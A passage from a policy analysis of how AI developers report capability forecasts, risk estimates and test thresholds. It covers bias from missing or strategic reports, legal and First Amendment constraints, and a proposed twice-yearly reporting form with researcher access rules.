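*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

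| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis, which includes the thresholds and risk limits that a study of bias needs, has the lowest figure in the last column. Even copying the best existing text wouldn't fill that gap. SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so another coder can check each judgement.

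All three projects measure what companies disclose or promise. SaferAI's researchers caution that they score whether a commitment is present, not its quality, and that companies may not keep their commitments. If Alder published a full forecast for its next capability tier, it would get the same score whether its models arrived on the predicted dates or always eight months early.

Once forecasts have resolved, researchers could test whether companies with better documents also forecast better. With twelve companies, a correlation would need to be at least about 0.58 to reach the usual 5% significance level, so researchers could detect only a strong relationship.

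### Which studies each format allows

In the table, "evaluators only" means people with inside access could do the study within their agreed scope, and "few cases" means the public has usable data on a handful of examples.

| Format | Calibration of forecasts | Comparison of risk estimates | Movement of thresholds | First-party against third-party scores | Revision of commitments | Incidents against prior estimates |
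|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks after Seoul | Not possible | Not possible | Few cases | Not possible | Public | Not possible |
| OECD reports | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Public | Not possible |
| Model reports | Not possible | Not possible | Few cases | Few cases | Not possible | Few cases |
| Anthropic's risk reports, with METR's reviews | Not possible | Not possible | Evaluators only | Few cases | Not possible | Few cases |
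| Frontier Risk Report, if repeated | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Evaluators only | Not possible | Evaluators only |
| Evaluators inside companies | Evaluators only | Not possible | Evaluators only | Evaluators only | Evaluators only | Evaluators only |
| Indexes and framework scores | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Public | Not possible |

Nobody can compare developers' risk estimates in any of these formats, because the companies don't state them in a common form. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it studies different things at each. Evaluators could make the estimates comparable with little effort by asking every company they work inside the same ten numerical questions.

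Voluntary practice goes further than the law mainly in giving outsiders access to unreleased models. The EU Code gives independent evaluators access to models on the market, while METR tested the strongest models that four companies had in-house and read their raw reasoning. Meta took part although it has not signed the Code. Evaluators can also publish some limits on their own work that audit reports don't have to include. The Illinois act requires an auditor to describe the kinds of information it reviewed, but not to list what the developer refused to provide.

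Companies can also end voluntary access more easily than access required by law. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so an 18-month forecast made on the first day of either would still be unresolved when the evaluators left. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its project as a step towards fuller access, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. To measure bias, someone would have to keep the forecasts from each visit and ask the same questions again on the next.

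## Missing reports and strategic answers

Even if evaluators asked every company the same questions, they would depend on the companies to answer, and to answer honestly. A developer may have a lawful reason not to file a report, or a commercial reason to choose answers for their effect on readers. Reports missing at random would only leave researchers with less data. But developers often withhold or slant a report because of what it would show, and a better form can't remove the resulting bias.

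### Why reports go missing

The state laws tie the fullest reports to public releases, so researchers can miss the errors they are looking for. Suppose Alder forecasts that it will reach its next capability tier on 1 July 2028. An internal model reaches the tier on 1 November 2027, but Alder releases no model at that tier until 1 July 2028. A researcher with only the public reports would record no error, although Alder reached the tier eight months earlier than it forecast.

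If a report is due before a model's launch, staff are likely to rush it, and a company can avoid filing it by not releasing the model. Requiring reports on fixed dates, including for internal models, would reduce both problems.

Compute limits exclude some developers altogether. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed to build an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations this year would need 10^26 next year, which is California's limit, and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. A newcomer could then build it without having to report. The data would increasingly omit companies that advanced through better methods, and forecasters may find that kind of progress the hardest to predict.

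The revenue limit has a similar effect. A start-up that grows fast enough to pass $500 million a year in revenue may have been surprised by how quickly its own models improved, but its forecasts from before it passed the limit will be missing.

Redactions remove individual findings from a report. Suppose Birch runs ten tests of dangerous capabilities. Seven scores average 15 points below their thresholds, and three average 2 points below. Birch redacts those three because the details could help an attacker. Readers then calculate an average distance of 15 points, when the true figure is about 11. Birch may have acted responsibly, but the redactions still make its model look safer than it is. If Birch published the number of results it withheld, readers would at least know that three of the ten were missing.

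### How far missing reports could change the answer

Researchers can calculate how much difference the missing reports could make without knowing why they are missing. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which gives an upper and lower bound instead of a single estimate.

Suppose eight developers should each file the same number of forecasts, but only five do. Of the forecasts filed, 70% prove too late, meaning that the model arrived before the forecast date. If m is the share that would have been too late at the other three developers, the share for all eight is

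(5 × 70% + 3 × m) / 8

Since m must be between 0% and 100%, the share for all eight is between about 44% and 81%. The lower figure is below half, so researchers can't conclude that most forecasts were too late.

| Developers that file | Lowest possible share too late | Highest possible share too late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 44% | 81% |
| 6 of 8 | 53% | 78% |
| 7 of 8 | 61% | 74% |
| 8 of 8 | 70% | 70% |

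If a sixth developer filed and the share stayed at 70%, the lower bound would rise above 50%. The regulator would therefore gain more by pursuing one missing developer than by asking the five that have already filed for extra forecasts. Luck widens the range further, and more forecasts would reduce that effect, but they would not narrow the bounds in the table.

Researchers can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing forecasts. If they assume that between 50% and 90% of these would have been too late, the share for all eight is between 63% and 78%. Readers who doubt that assumption can substitute their own.

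Asking every developer the same questions puts much tighter bounds on the average error of their probability forecasts when some reports are missing. Suppose five of eight developers report probabilities that average 30%, but 42% of the events happen, giving a mean signed error of −12 points. If the other three were asked different questions, their average error could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the average for all eight could be from −45 to +30. If all eight were asked the same questions, researchers know that 42% of the events happened for the missing developers too. Those developers' average error must then be between −42 and +58 points, and the average for all eight between −23 and +14.

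Errors measured in months have no such bounds, because a missing date could be wrong by any amount. This is another reason to ask for the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose Cedar estimates a 40% chance that criminals will use its new model in a serious cyberattack within a year. Its managers read the estimate and add a filter that cuts the chance to 5%, and no attack happens. Cedar's recorded error is +40 points, although the estimate was right when Cedar made it.

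If Cedar did this with 20 models, about one attack would happen, and Cedar's mean signed error would be 40 − 5 = +35 points. A regulator who corrected for this apparent pessimism would subtract 35 points from the next 40% warning, leaving 5%. A developer who saw the corrected figure might decide not to add the filter that had been preventing the attacks.

Cedar can avoid this by filing two estimates, 40% without the filter and 5% with it, and later recording whether it used the filter. If it did, researchers would compare the 5% estimate with what happened and leave the 40% estimate unscored.

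The estimate of 40% would remain untested, because nobody would see what happened without the filter. Researchers can't use models released without filters to test such high estimates if developers leave filters off mainly when they expect little danger. For example, if developers add a filter whenever their estimate for the unfiltered model is above 10%, researchers can check estimates of 5% but not of 40%.

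If Cedar knows it will add the filter, it can state any probability for the case without the filter at no risk to its record, and a high number would make the filter look more valuable. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen and colleagues, 2011) showed that scores can guarantee honest forecasts about alternative decisions only if every alternative has some chance of being chosen. For a minor harm, such as spam, a developer could turn on a new filter for a random half of its users first and test both estimates. Nobody should run that experiment with weapons. Staged attacks in a closed network are a safer substitute, but they test whether an attack would succeed, not whether criminals would attempt one.

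### Vague, wide and copied answers

A developer can satisfy a disclosure duty with an answer that nobody could prove wrong. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may meet duties to disclose their training data with phrases like "publicly available online content", or by listing thousands of sources without showing which ones matter. A capability forecast could be just as uninformative if it said only that the developer expects "significant progress in the coming period".

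Requiring numbers doesn't fully solve this. Alder could give an 80% range of 2027 to 2047 for its next capability tier. If it always files ranges this wide, it will never miss, and researchers will eventually notice. With honest 80% ranges and independent outcomes, Alder would get 20 out of 20 forecasts right only about 1% of the time. But Alder might take several years to make 20 forecasts that can be checked, and until then readers would learn almost nothing from its answers.

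*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses an economic model to show that managers may ignore their own information and imitate others because a shared mistake damages their reputations less than being wrong alone. If some developers likewise file last year's industry average as their own forecast, researchers will underestimate how much developers differ. If all developers filed under seal on the same day, they could not copy each other's current filings, though staff at different companies might still share their answers beforehand.

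Over-reporting is a further risk. Shen and colleagues write that after American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise mark every harm as "possible". This would protect the developer if something went wrong but wouldn't help readers decide which harms to prepare for.

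### Tests that nobody runs

A company that skips a test has no result to disclose, and skipping may cost it less than a bad result would. Suppose Alder sees a 30% chance that a new biology test will put its model over a threshold, which would delay the launch at a cost of $50 million. Running the test then has an expected cost of $15 million, plus the cost of the test itself. If the maximum fine for skipping the test is $1 million, Alder expects to save money by skipping it, even if it is certain to be caught.

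Alder may still run the test because its staff care about safety, because it fears for its reputation, or because a disaster would cost far more than a delay. But the fine adds little to these reasons. A regulator could reverse the incentive by treating any model without a result as if it had crossed the threshold. Skipping the test would then cost Alder $50 million for certain. Alder could still run the test badly, so the rule would need minimum standards for elicitation.

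Chemical companies have faced similar incentives. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American liability law rewards manufacturers for not studying their products. Injured people have to prove that a chemical harmed them, which is difficult without research, and a company that does the research may produce evidence against itself.

### When honesty costs more than a bad score

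Because the Brier score rewards honest forecasts, statisticians call it a proper scoring rule. If a developer believes the probability is q but states p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better, and the first term is zero only when the developer is honest. But this encourages honesty only if the developer cares about its score.

Suppose a full point on the Brier score is worth $1 million to Birch in reputation, and every ten percentage points of stated risk add $20,000 to its expected legal costs. If Birch believes a risk is 30% but states 20%, its expected score worsens by 0.1² = 0.01. This costs Birch $10,000 in reputation but saves it $20,000 in legal costs. Birch's cheapest answer is 20%. If the legal costs were at least three times as high, its cheapest answer would be 0%.

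Even a small legal cost leads to some understatement. Lowering an honest answer by one percentage point worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, worth $100 to Birch, and saves $2,000 in legal costs. A better scoring formula wouldn't fix this, because under any smooth proper scoring rule a tiny lie barely worsens the expected score. Regulators would have to reduce the legal cost of honest answers or make accuracy more valuable to developers, for instance by demanding smaller safety margins from those with good records.

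If all developers face the same legal pressure, their answers will be biased in the same direction even if their private beliefs are accurate. A regulator could correct for that, but corrections based on earlier years may no longer work if a court ruling changes the legal risk.

### How filings become evidence

California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying misleading information. These penalties are well suited to facts such as a test's score or date, but they are harder to apply to a probability, because a stated risk of 5% isn't false just because the event happened.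 A prosecutor would need evidence that the developer believed something else.

Investors can also sue if a company tells them one thing and a regulator another. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* how the new AI filings could be used in such suits. They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

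Their main example is a suit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. In 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what had happened. In March 2025 a federal judge compared the two accounts and let key claims go ahead.

The same judge let investors sue over Cruise's claim that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term defined in an engineering standard, but not over the looser phrase "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues conclude that companies are safer using "plain, nontechnical language" in public. That advice is reasonable for their clients, but researchers need companies to use technical terms with clear definitions.

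Candid warnings can also be used against a company. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November 2026 to halt development of the most advanced models. The complaint quotes executives' statements about catastrophic harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared, but a company lawyer could reasonably see the suit as a reason to keep an estimate of a 10% chance of disaster out of any public filing.

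A low number isn't always legally safer. After a disaster, a developer that had put the risk at 10% might seem reckless for releasing the model, while one that had put it at 0.01% might seem to have misled the public. A word like "moderate" is easier to defend than either number.

### Can a government compel a forecast?

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a court might apply.

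| Standard | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer*, for some commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

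xAI is testing these standards in a challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the decision. Bernal reasoned that the summaries help customers compare models, which makes them commercial speech, and applied the middle standard. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end but had not shown that it was likely to.

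xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to reverse the decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A lawyer for one of the groups opposing the suit told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California.

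xAI also argued that AB 2013 is too vague. Bernal thought this unlikely to succeed, partly because the law follows the loose term "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. A form with exact questions should therefore be easier to defend against a charge of vagueness, as well as more useful to researchers.

The Ninth Circuit's 9 November ruling in a climate case may matter more for forecasts. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let California require large companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court also found that requiring companies to report emissions from suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment.

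By analogy, a court might accept a duty to report test scores, dates and computing power but reject a duty to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, and a forecast is a judgement. The Ninth Circuit blocked an earlier law's requirement that online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children, because it made them give opinions on harmful content. The argument that businesses would be stating their own views, not repeating the government's, didn't save that requirement, so it may not help California defend a duty to forecast. Confidential filing may not solve the problem either, because those assessments were for the state, not the public.

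American legislators could require developers to disclose only the forecasts they already make for their own planning. In a case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing content policies, and existing forecasts might count as similar facts. But developers could then stop writing forecasts down, just as they might stop running tests. Either way, legislators should put forecasts and test results in separate sections of the law, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force, as happened with the climate rules.

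### A safe harbour for forecasts

Congress dealt with a similar fear of lawsuits in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act's safe harbour protects public companies from private suits over forecasts, such as next year's earnings, if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. If the warnings are missing, investors must still prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false. Federal regulators can still take action.

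One objection is that this protects careless forecasters, since a company that never checked its figures didn't know they were false. It may even protect dishonest ones, because a forecast needs to meet only one of the law's two conditions, and several appeals courts have read the law as protecting a knowingly false forecast that came with adequate warnings.

Research on the law suggests that protection leads companies to make more forecasts. In the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that more computer and pharmaceutical companies forecast their earnings and sales after the law passed, and that the average number of forecasts rose. The study compared periods before and after the law, so the technology boom of the late 1990s may explain some of the increase.

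Increasing the number of forecasts does not necessarily make them more honest. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken 2005) found that managers' willingness to slant earnings forecasts in their own interest depended on how easily investors could detect it. This suggests that a safe harbour for AI forecasts should cover only those that outsiders can check. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard 2016) studied companies' risk warnings. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued wrote more of them, updated them more and made them easier to read. The other companies caught up after regulators made the warnings compulsory, so a mandate can improve disclosures that remain poor under a safe harbour alone.

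An AI version could protect only forecasts that include a number, a deadline and a resolution rule, and that the developer files on time. A statement like "We expect significant progress" would get no protection, so lawyers would have a reason to prefer precise answers. The protection should not cover false test scores or forecasts that contradict the developer's own internal estimates. A state could offer this protection only against claims under state law, so Congress would have to act to protect developers from federal securities suits.

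The objection about carelessness is weaker for capability forecasts than for estimates of catastrophe. A developer that guesses when its next model will arrive will build up a bad public record within a few years. Events may never expose a careless estimate of the chance of a pandemic. If the pandemic did happen, the estimate could be some of the victims' best evidence of what the developer knew, so legislators should be much more reluctant to protect such estimates than capability forecasts.

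## A reporting form and rules of access for researchers

A safe harbour for precise forecasts would work best alongside a form that asks for them. Neither California nor the EU has such a form, but two published proposals contain parts of one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should report and to whom, but leaves the timing open. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that listed companies explain each year how they manage AI. They would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and label the main items so that software can compare them. Neither proposal includes probabilities with deadlines, so a form for studying bias has to add them.

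### The five parts

A developer would fill in the form twice a year, giving its position on 1 January and 1 July.

| Part | What the developer enters | Type of field |
|---|---|---|
| A. Common questions | The probability of each of twelve events within six months, and of harm in one hypothetical scenario | Percentages, with decimals allowed |
| B. Own models | For each risk, the next capability tier, the test that will settle the forecast, and the probability of reaching the tier within 6, 12, 24 and 36 months | Identifiers and four percentages |
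| C. Risk estimates | The probability of a defined harm within 12 months, with and without safeguards; the range of damage; the word the developer uses for this risk in public | Two percentages, two amounts and a word |
| D. Thresholds and scores | The test and its version, the threshold, the duty it triggers, the latest score and its standard error, the date the developer learned the score, who ran the test and with what settings | Identifiers, numbers, a date and choices from a list |
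| E. Outcomes and corrections | Which entry this concerns, whether the event happened, when it happened, when the developer found out, and any corrected value with the reason | Identifier; yes, no or undetermined; dates; number; text |

Every entry also has the developer's identifier and the filing date. A developer may leave a field blank only if it picks a reason from a list, such as "no such test" or "withheld for security", so researchers can count the gaps. A free-text box follows each part.

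The outcomes of the events in Part A should be known within six months, so that consecutive rounds don't overlap. Twelve new questions every six months would produce 144 events in six years, three times the 48 in the earlier example. Part B covers longer periods. The answers to the hypothetical scenario can never be checked, but all the developers assess the same one, so researchers can compare their attitudes to risk.

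A developer with four tiers ahead of it and six tests would enter about 70 numbers and dates each time.

### One entry from forecast to resolution

Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose cyber forecast was eight months late, had filed that forecast on this form.

| Date | What Alder files |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Forecast B-14, for the cyber tier at which a model solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours. Probabilities: 3% by 1 July 2027, 10% by 1 January 2028, 75% by 1 January 2029 and 96% by 1 January 2030. Rule: any Alder model, released or not, scores at least 50% on version 2 of a named test with 200 challenges. Corrections count if Alder files them within 90 days of the first full test |
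| 1 July 2027 | Outcome of B-14 at six months: no. New forecast B-21, for the same tier: 30% by 1 January 2028 |
| 1 January 2028 | Outcome of B-14 and B-21: yes. Unreleased model M-07 finished training on 1 November 2027 and had its first full test on 15 November. It solved 108 of 200 challenges (54%, with a standard error of 3.5 points) |
| 10 February 2028 | Correction: 20 challenges were faulty. Without them, M-07 solved 92 of 180 (51%). The outcome is still yes |

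The signed errors of B-14 are 0.03 − 0 = +0.03 at six months and 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 at twelve months. Researchers already know that the 24-month and 36-month forecasts will resolve as yes, but they should wait until 2029 and 2030 to add them. Other developers' forecasts for those dates will be open until then, so adding Alder's now would overrepresent capabilities that arrived early.

Alder's July forecast has an error of −0.70, so Alder was moving in the right direction but too slowly. Researchers can see this only because B-21 didn't replace B-14. If the correction had lowered the score to 49%, the outcome would have changed to no, under a rule that Alder filed before it had any score to protect.

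### Which fields matter most

Researchers can use the form for five kinds of study: measuring how well calibrated forecasts were, comparing risk estimates, tracking how thresholds moved, comparing first-party with third-party scores, and checking incidents against earlier estimates. To track revised commitments, they need only dated copies of safety frameworks. The table ranks each field by how many of the five kinds of study would be impossible without it.

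| Field | Studies lost without it | In the smallest set? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim, or test and version | All five | Yes |
| The probability, threshold or score as a number | All five | Yes |
| Date of the statement | All except first-party against third-party scores | Yes |
| Developer's identifier | All except calibration for the industry as a whole | Yes |
| Resolution rule and outcome | Calibration, incidents | Yes |
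| Model identifier | First-party against third-party scores, incidents | Yes |
| Date the developer learned the score | Movement of thresholds | Yes |
| Test settings | First-party against third-party scores | No |
| Reasons and assumptions | None, but errors are harder to explain | No |

These seven fields, applied to the common questions and to thresholds, are the smallest set worth mandating. With six tests, a developer would enter 31 items besides the identifiers, consisting of 13 probabilities and 18 thresholds, scores and dates. Mandating only this set would leave out forecasts beyond six months and developers' estimates of their own models' risks. The form omits test settings because they vary by test and could easily become its longest part. A developer could instead give them to an outside tester whenever the two compare scores.

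### Fixed dates and permanent records

Kolt and colleagues ask whether developers should report at set times or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, but don't choose between the two. Strauss and colleagues think the importance of the information matters more than how often companies report. They propose that companies report serious AI incidents when they happen, just as listed companies must already report serious cyber incidents within four business days.

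Their own data show what can go wrong when companies choose what to report. They collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies made to the SEC between November 2022 and September 2025, on a form meant for important events. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text, a small language model classified two-thirds as positive in tone and 18% as negative. The SEC had no dedicated item for AI incidents, which probably explains part of the imbalance, but a researcher would still get a flattering picture from these filings. Developers should therefore report incidents promptly and everything else, including results for models they keep in-house, on fixed dates.

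Models and tests need permanent identifiers because their names vary. Reuel and colleagues found one OpenAI model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Test names can be even less precise. A score of 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on "MATH" turned out to be its accuracy on one advanced section of a 500-question version. A public registry could assign numbers, never to be reused, to each model before its training ends and to every version, section and scoring method of each test.

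A correction should appear next to the original entry instead of replacing it, as in *Every Eval Ever*. If the regulator keeps filings secret for a time, it can publish a fingerprint of each file on the filing date. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the file becomes public, readers can recompute the code to check that nobody has changed the file. The archive should keep everything for at least ten years after the last forecast in it resolves.

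### What happened when company accounts became machine-readable

From 2009, the SEC made listed companies label the numbers in their accounts in a format called XBRL, so that software could read them. At first the largest companies had to label every number in the footnotes, where most of the detail is, while smaller ones did not. Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, compared the two groups and found that companies that had to label their footnotes began to put more numbers in them, although the rule didn't require any new information. Blankespoor attributes this to investors, who could now compare companies easily and would notice what was missing. The increase was larger at complicated companies and smaller at those whose investors were already sophisticated, which fits that explanation.

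*Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts' information environment?* also reports that analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another after the footnote rule took effect. AI developers might respond less strongly than listed companies, since investors may not reward them for publishing a danger score.

However, Dhole, Lobo and colleagues found in *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (2015) that companies' accounts became less comparable in the first years of the mandate. A plausible cause is custom tags, which are labels a company invents when no standard one fits. SEC staff repeat a warning in *U.S. GAAP* (2024) that these tags could make companies harder to compare. XBRL US (2018), which promotes the format, put the share of custom tags at 11% in 2011 and 9% in 2017 for companies using American accounting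 rules. The share was 16% among companies that used international rules and were filing in the format for the first time.

Some custom tags reflect carelessness rather than unusual business. According to *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight*, companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create them, and companies used fewer after the SEC questioned their filings. An AI form should therefore have no custom fields in its core numerical section, and the regulator should query odd entries starting with the first round of filings.

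### The case against a standard form

The science of testing AI models is young, so a form could lock in whichever tests existed when officials wrote it. Developers might then train their models to do well on those tests. A form also adds work. Reuel and colleagues observe that filling in new forms repeats much of what evaluators already do for model reports, and that few people have adopted such forms in the past. They prefer a permissive standard that accepts partly completed records.

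Their own database shows the weakness of a permissive standard. Every record has a score, but the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. One optional field, for stating whether a test is still in use or has a successor, is empty in every record. Researchers are unlikely to get an answer that is optional and doesn't benefit the developer.

Accountants face the same choice over custom tags. CPA Australia, a professional body, notes that banning them makes companies easier to compare, while allowing them lets companies explain what is particular to their business. A form can allow both comparison and explanation if it has a small compulsory core and free text around it. Suppose Cedar thinks a hacking test has become a poor measure of danger. It still enters the score, and uses the text box to explain the fault and describe a better test. If several developers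 describe the same better test, it should go into the next version of the core. The law should name the fields and leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them every six months.

Filling in the form would be a modest expense for companies with over $500 million in revenue. If each of the 70 entries took a skilled employee two hours, a round would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Preparing the files should become cheaper with practice. Small listed companies paid a median of $8,000 a year for XBRL filing in 2014 and $2,500 a few years later, according to Accounting Today. Even so, CFA Institute's *The Cost of Structured Data* (2017) describes companies that still saw structured data as a compliance burden. For AI developers, the larger expense would be running tests they would otherwise have dropped, which is a good reason to keep the number of tests small.

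### Who writes and settles the questions

Developers should not write the common questions, because they could choose ones that make them look accurate. But they should comment on drafts, since they know where the wording is ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive safety reports to have secure systems, technical skill, independence and the power to act. Those who write the questions need all of these except the power to act. In Europe, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, which advises on the AI Act, could write them. A US state could appoint a university or a nonprofit that takes no money from developers.

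Before using a question, the panel could ask two outsiders to decide its correct answer under each of ten invented outcomes. If they disagree about more than one, the question needs rewording. The panel would publish the final questions two weeks before the filing date, and nobody would see any answers until every developer had filed or missed the deadline.

Two people who didn't write the question would each settle it separately. If they disagreed, a third would decide. Publishing the number of disagreements would show researchers how much the result depends on judgement. In Part B, developers run the tests that settle their own forecasts, so an outside tester should repeat a random sample of those tests.

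### Retiring questions without breaking the series

The panel could retire a test from future rounds once most developers' latest models score above 95%. It must still settle the forecasts already open on that test, or the data will omit the cases where models improved fastest.

Agreement among developers isn't enough reason to drop a question. If all eight developers give an event a 2% chance, researchers can't use the question to study how they differ, but could use it to find a mistake they share. The panel could put the same question to outside forecasters and drop it only if the forecasters also say about 2%.

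Replacing questions does little harm to the study of forecasts, because the error p − o has the same meaning for any yes-or-no event. But the panel should keep the mix of topics steady, for example by asking six questions on test scores, four on realistic tasks and two on incidents in every round. If developers underestimate test scores but not incidents, a shift towards incidents would make their bias appear to shrink.

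Thresholds need more care, since a score of 70% on one test may mean the same as 50% on another. To make the scores comparable, developers can run both tests on the same models for at least two rounds. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test and 40%, 52% and 64% on the new one. Each 10 points on the old test correspond to 12 on the new, so an old threshold of 75% corresponds to 58%. If Cedar sets its new threshold at 70%, researchers can see that it has loosened the threshold by about 12 points. The conversion is rough with so few models, and it fails if models already score near 100% on the old test, so developers have to start running both tests before scores get that high.

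### Who may see the answers

Access can differ by field. In Oliver and Bommasani's *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice*, a form for basic facts about models marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Kolt and colleagues would give only governments the details of how developers train models. They would share information about risks and safeguards with governments, independent experts and any other developers that contribute reports of their own.

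| Form of access | Value for research | Risk to security and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Highest, because anyone can repeat or challenge a study | High for forecasts about a developer's own models and for details of dangerous tests |
| Publication after a delay | Almost as high for errors in forecasts, but regulators and the public learn of problems late | Low for commercial plans once they are out of date; instructions for building a weapon stay dangerous |
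| Secure research facility | High for approved researchers, who can study individual developers and link scores to thresholds; others can't easily check their work | Low if staff inspect results before they leave the building |
| Aggregates only | Limited to the average bias of the industry | Lowest, though readers can sometimes work out one company's answer by subtraction |

Delaying publication protects developers and barely hinders a study of forecasts, because nobody can calculate an error until the outcome is known. If Alder gave a 95% chance that some company would pass a hard test by June, its rivals could guess that Alder already had a model that could pass it. The regulator should publish the questions, the rules and the list of blanks immediately, the answers to Part A once the questions settle, and Part B after two years.

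Researchers should study Parts C and D in a secure facility, at least while those parts concern unreleased models. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers study confidential business records this way. The regulator should be able to refuse a project only on grounds it has published, since otherwise it could admit only researchers it expected to be friendly. It should remove secrets from the results but not unwelcome findings. Releasing only aggregates is a fallback for a regulator that can't get agreement on anything else.

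### Why removing names hardly protects eight companies

If a regulator published everything at once with codes in place of names, readers might still be able to identify developers, because there are so few. Suppose a file shows that Developer 5 publishes its models' weights, reached a new cyber tier in late 2027 and finished no training run in the six months before that. If each of these facts is true of half the companies, independently of the others, the three together would narrow eight companies to one, or 80 companies to ten.

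If each developer has a permanent code, readers who identify a developer in one round can find all its other answers. The regulator could issue new codes every round, but then researchers couldn't follow a developer over time. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from some reports to protect reputations, but recognize that readers may infer the developer from the tests it ran. They would give the named version to governments with secure systems. Researchers could also be allowed to read it in a secure facility, with penalties for leaks.

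### The smallest changes to SB 53 and the EU Code

Neither Kolt and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues propose the following amendments, which are inferences from the gaps in the two texts.

| Present rule | Smallest useful change |
|---|---|
| **SB 53:** model reports summarize risk assessments and their results | For each threshold, add the test and version, the threshold, the score and the date the developer learned it |
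| **SB 53:** a developer that materially changes its framework publishes a justification | Add the old and new thresholds and the latest score on each test |
| **SB 53:** developers summarize risks from internal use every three months or on a schedule they choose | Require the same facts about thresholds, on fixed dates |
| **SB 53:** only people with a specific need to know may see those summaries, and developers keep redacted passages for five years | Admit approved researchers under the same secrecy, and extend the period to ten years |
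| **Measure 1.1:** forecasts may be date ranges or probability distributions | Require probabilities at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months, and answers to the common questions, every 1 January and 1 July |
| **Measure 3.4:** risk estimates may be words or numbers | Require a probability over 12 months next to any word |
| **Measures 1.3 and 7.6:** changelogs explain how and why a document changed | Show each old threshold next to the new one, with the latest scores |
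| **Measure 10.2:** developers publish summaries where necessary | Add signatories' consent to research in a secure facility and to delayed publication |

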